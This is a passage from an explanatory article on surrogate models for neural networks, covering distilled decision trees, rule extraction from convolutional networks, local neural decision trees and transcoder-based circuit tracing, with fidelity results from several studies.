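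The paper doesn't work through a tree or rule set, but its framework implies how to test one. The researcher would report the tree's fidelity with a margin of error, then look for other trees of similar size that fit about as well. If the tree is supposed to show which features the network uses, the test inputs must include some with single features changed. In the bail experiment, the best surrogate with race and the best one without it differed by only 0.7 points, which is fewer than 60 defendants in roughly 8,000 test cases. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but a researcher who extracted only the surrogate without race would have no reason to suspect a problem.

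Comparison with random networks is less useful for trees than for probes. An exact tree matches its network with 100% fidelity, even if the network is random, so its p-value is 1 even though it is correct. A high p-value means that the good fit isn't evidence of anything the network learned, but the tree may still be true of the network. To check this, researchers would learn more from testing the tree on altered inputs and comparing it with rival trees.

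## Can surrogates still be built for very deep networks?

DeepRED and ECLAIRE ran on networks with at most five hidden layers, while many networks in use today have dozens. Researchers have also built surrogates for deeper networks, but every attempt so far has had a drawback. Small trees lose fidelity, more faithful rule sets contain thousands of rules, and each local surrogate applies to only one input. The most ambitious recent method replaces parts of the network with more readable ones, then uses attribution to find out which of the new parts matter.

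### Training a tree to imitate the network

In knowledge distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student usually sees the teacher's probability for every class, so it can learn that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree as the student. Instead of testing one pixel, each split in their tree takes a weighted sum of all the pixels and sends the image to the right with probability

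p = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are the split's weights and bias, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes, and the tree answers with the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it would have made every split in the tree part of the explanation.

On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 trained only on the true labels classified at most 94.45% of test images correctly. Training on a mixture of the true labels and a network's outputs raised this to 96.76%. The network, which had three hidden layers, reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the last two accuracies put the tree's fidelity between 96.0% and 97.6%. On letter recognition, the tree reached 81.0% and its teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%, so the tree's fidelity was at most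 85.1%.

A tree of depth 8 has 255 splits, and with 784 weights per split, the path to one leaf involves over 6,000 weights. It is easier to read than that sounds because each split's weights can be viewed as a picture. In a smaller tree, one split separates 3s from 8s by the ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join up to make an 8. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the first split separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. A heatmap for one input doesn't show general rules like these. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, so its accuracy matters more than its fidelity to the network, but a tree used to explain a network that stays in use needs high fidelity.

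### Students that fail to match their teachers

Making a student as large as its teacher does not guarantee that it will match the teacher's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student with the same weights would have matched its teacher perfectly. With LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST, student and teacher gave the same top answer on over 99% of test images. With the much deeper ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data.

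The main obstacle was training. With a large or varied training set, students didn't even match their teachers on the images they had trained on. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images rose only from 79.0% after 300 passes through the data to 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student still failed to match the teacher. At 37.5% or more, it reached nearly 100% agreement, which suggests that the student was able to match the teacher but training achieved this only when it started close enough to the teacher's weights.

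A surrogate's low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that no better surrogate of the same size exists. These experiments don't show that depth was the cause, because LeNet-5 and ResNet-56 were trained on different tasks. The obstacle may not affect ordinary tree-building algorithms, which choose splits one at a time instead of adjusting all the weights together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students always fell short of 100% fidelity. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well a student performed and how closely it agreed with its teacher.

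High fidelity can also be misleading, because two models that are usually right will usually agree even if neither learned from the other. When Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different teacher, those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Using the network's internal values might make a faithful tree easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils networks into trees in polynomial time, provided that weighted sums of the network's hidden values reveal every step of the tree, such as "x1 is on and x2 is off". The XOR network fails this strong condition for the four-leaf tree, because its hidden layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) identical values, so no weighted sum can show which input is on.

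### Rules from convolutional networks

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) extracts IF-THEN rules from convolutional networks, including versions of VGG, the 16-layer image network. Before training or fine-tuning, the researchers add a layer after the input that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a fixed number of steps. The network's answer can then change only at those steps, which gives the algorithm a finite list of thresholds to try:

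1. Take one training image and start with an empty rule.
2. Add the condition on a single pixel that most increases the rule's fidelity, meaning the share of the training images it covers that get the same answer from the network. Repeat until fidelity reaches 100% or the algorithm has taken 20 steps.
3. Do this for every training image. Then keep rules, starting with those that cover the most images, until every training image has at least one.

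The bound on the running time grows with the square of the number of training images and doesn't contain the number of layers. One extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

| Task and network | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 96.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, VGG | 96.4% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| Happy or unhappy faces, VGG | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
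| Cracks in buildings, VGG | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The two MNIST rows come close to providing the test of premise 1 that was missing for DeepRED. The task and the extractor are the same and the networks are almost equally accurate (99.43% and 99.47%), but VGG is several times deeper. The rule sets have the same fidelity and almost the same size. One reason is that both networks classify nearly every image correctly, so the extractor received almost the same labels from each. But that would be true of any two accurate networks for this task, regardless of depth.

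The fidelity figures probably overstate how well the rules capture the network. When an image satisfies rules for different classes, *Fidex and FidexGlo* keeps only those that agree with the network, so the rules alone can't classify that image. Also, the MNIST rules are right on 96.1% of test images and the networks on over 99.4%, so the two would agree on at least 95.5% even if the rules had been learned from the true labels alone.

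A set of 6,000 rules with about 34,000 conditions is too long to read, but single rules can be informative. For the crack detector, two rules that each cover over 4,000 training images require a dark spot near the centre and brightness elsewhere. The paper concludes that the network's strategy is to look for this pattern. The rules support this conclusion only as a description of which images the network labels "crack", because the algorithm never examined how the network calculates that label.

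Conditions about single pixels are hard to interpret, so some of the same researchers tried larger units. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) first train a small network to guess the class from a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, or 8 by 8 for faces. A second, deeper network receives these guesses along with the image, so the extracted rules can refer to how strongly a patch suggests a class. The rule sets were still large, even for MNIST, and grew with the variety of the images. Boutay and colleagues also count an image that satisfies no rule as agreement with the network, which raises the fidelity figure without explaining how that image was classified.

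### A tree around a single input

A surrogate can be much smaller if it only has to imitate the network near one input, but LIME's usual linear model can't represent thresholds or interactions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary decision tree to variations on the input, then rewrite it as a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. They replace every sharp threshold with a gradual one and fine-tune the small network to match the original more closely.

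They measure fidelity by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always guessing the average output. On the four 0/1 inputs of the XOR network, the best linear model always outputs ½ and scores 0, while the four-leaf tree scores 1. The table shows some of their results for networks with four hidden layers. GLIME is a variant of LIME that keeps the linear model but samples the variations differently.

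| Data | Linear LIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Trees helped most with the California data, where the linear model missed most of the variation in the network's output. But on the Ames data, both linear methods beat the neural tree, and on the breast cancer data, GLIME did slightly better with a linear model. GLIME's samples may lie closer to the input, where the network is easier to imitate.

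Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also explained a series of networks with more and more hidden layers. The linear model's R² fell most steeply, often to below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. Ordinary trees levelled off or got worse after two or three layers, while neural trees kept a high score. This counts against premise 2, since the linear model's coefficients are the attribution. However, depth may not be the cause, because adding layers normally adds units as well. Scores that low aren't inevitable in deeper networks either, since the linear model never scored below 0.24 in the main tests, which used four hidden layers.

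In principle, the neural tree restores the conditions and interactions that a list of scores leaves out. But because its thresholds are gradual, several leaves contribute to each output, and the path to any one leaf is only part of the explanation. Frosst and Hinton avoided this by using only one leaf for each output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos turn each tree back into a list of importance scores to measure how stable the explanations are. None of their three quality measures covers the tree's size. A bank could use such a tree to show an applicant where a threshold lies, but it would need a new tree for each applicant.

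### Replacing the network's parts

In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers took a different approach with language models. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Besides attention layers, a transformer has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Both kinds add their results to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The units in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

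A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that has many more units but keeps most of them at 0 for any given token. Its units, called features, are often easier to name, for example "the word *digital*" or "say a word that starts with D". Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to trace calculations through language models. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature contribute to its own MLP layer and all later ones. The method has six steps:

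1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the output of every MLP layer. The training objective penalises both errors and the number of active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token.
2. Put the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer's output and leave the attention layers alone. The result is the replacement model.
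3. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. This local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The results form a network of arrows called an attribution graph.
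5. Remove the features and arrows with little influence, and label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them.
6. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the fourth step, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the slope of t's input with respect to s. This is gradient × input, applied to features instead of words or pixels. Everything between two features is linear once the attention weights and normalisation are fixed, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input.

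For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so the tens digit was still correct. Scores for the tokens "36" and "59" would show neither route.

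The graph needs the intermediate feature for the pair "6 and 9" for the same reason that a single unit can't compute XOR. A feature computed in one step that responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't respond only to sums of 5.

### What the features miss

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model without corrections on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, this surrogate chose the same token on 50% of the prompts. It disagreed on the rest partly because errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones. Agreement would presumably be higher on easier text.

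The local replacement model always matches the original on its prompt, but only because the corrections make up for whatever the features missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features (the graph's replacement score), and the rest came from error nodes. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, was 0.80 for the same graph. For a request to write malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

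Results from 2026 depend heavily on the model and the test:

- *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on the small language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the second model took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.
- In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model chose the same next token as a language model with 0.6 billion parameters 98.7% of the time. The prompts all came from a narrow set of tasks, so this doesn't show that transcoders in general have improved from 50%.
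- *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 without any corrections. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.
- *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late MLP layers, but worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

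Matching the original model's outputs doesn't show that a surrogate's features work as the original does, which was also the main complaint against tree surrogates. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their graphs against interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the original and in the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. Depth is a difficulty for this kind of surrogate, as it was for DeepRED's chain of translations.

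Letting features skip layers makes the graphs shorter but possibly less accurate. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders confined to single layers gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. If the original model does build up its answer over several layers, the shorter graph doesn't show this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates the problem on a small logical model whose steps are known. The transcoder can replace a calculation with several steps by a sum of single steps that gives the same results, and the penalty on active features can favor this replacement.

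The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features at the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because that happened in the attention layers. By default, the graphs omit inactive features too, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

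### A global surrogate with local explanations

Circuit tracing combines a surrogate with attribution, so researchers don't have to choose between them. The replacement model is a global surrogate because it runs on any prompt, but nobody can read its 10 million features. Attribution picks out the few that matter for one prompt, and the surrogate's features are more meaningful to score than single units. The combined explanation is still local and takes work to read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the researchers then group the nodes by hand.

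A graph for one prompt doesn't show which other prompts the model handles in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a "say *during*" feature across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, and found that no single feature was active on all twelve. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses gender learns little from a graph without a gender feature, because the model might use gender on another prompt, or the information might pass through an error node or the attention layers.

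The replacement model contains connections between features that stay the same for every prompt. In two-digit addition, where the researchers could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 problems, most of these connections made sense and gave a general version of the graph for 36+59. Elsewhere, they were mostly hard to understand. Many strong connections have no effect because they join features that are never active together. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together removes many of these, but it also removes connections through which one feature consistently prevents another from being active.

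Short global rules may be possible for some parts of a deep network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large pre-trained networks for tables of data. A rule must closely match the network's probabilities, accuracy and individual answers. It must also keep matching after the researchers disable or simplify the parts of the network that the rule doesn't mention, which excludes rules that fit only by coincidence. For several versions of the network TabICL, a rule based on the average features of each class passed all four tests. The rule is far shorter than any of the rule sets for images, but it refers to features in the network's eleventh layer rather than to table columns such as age or income. It therefore explains only the last step of the decision.
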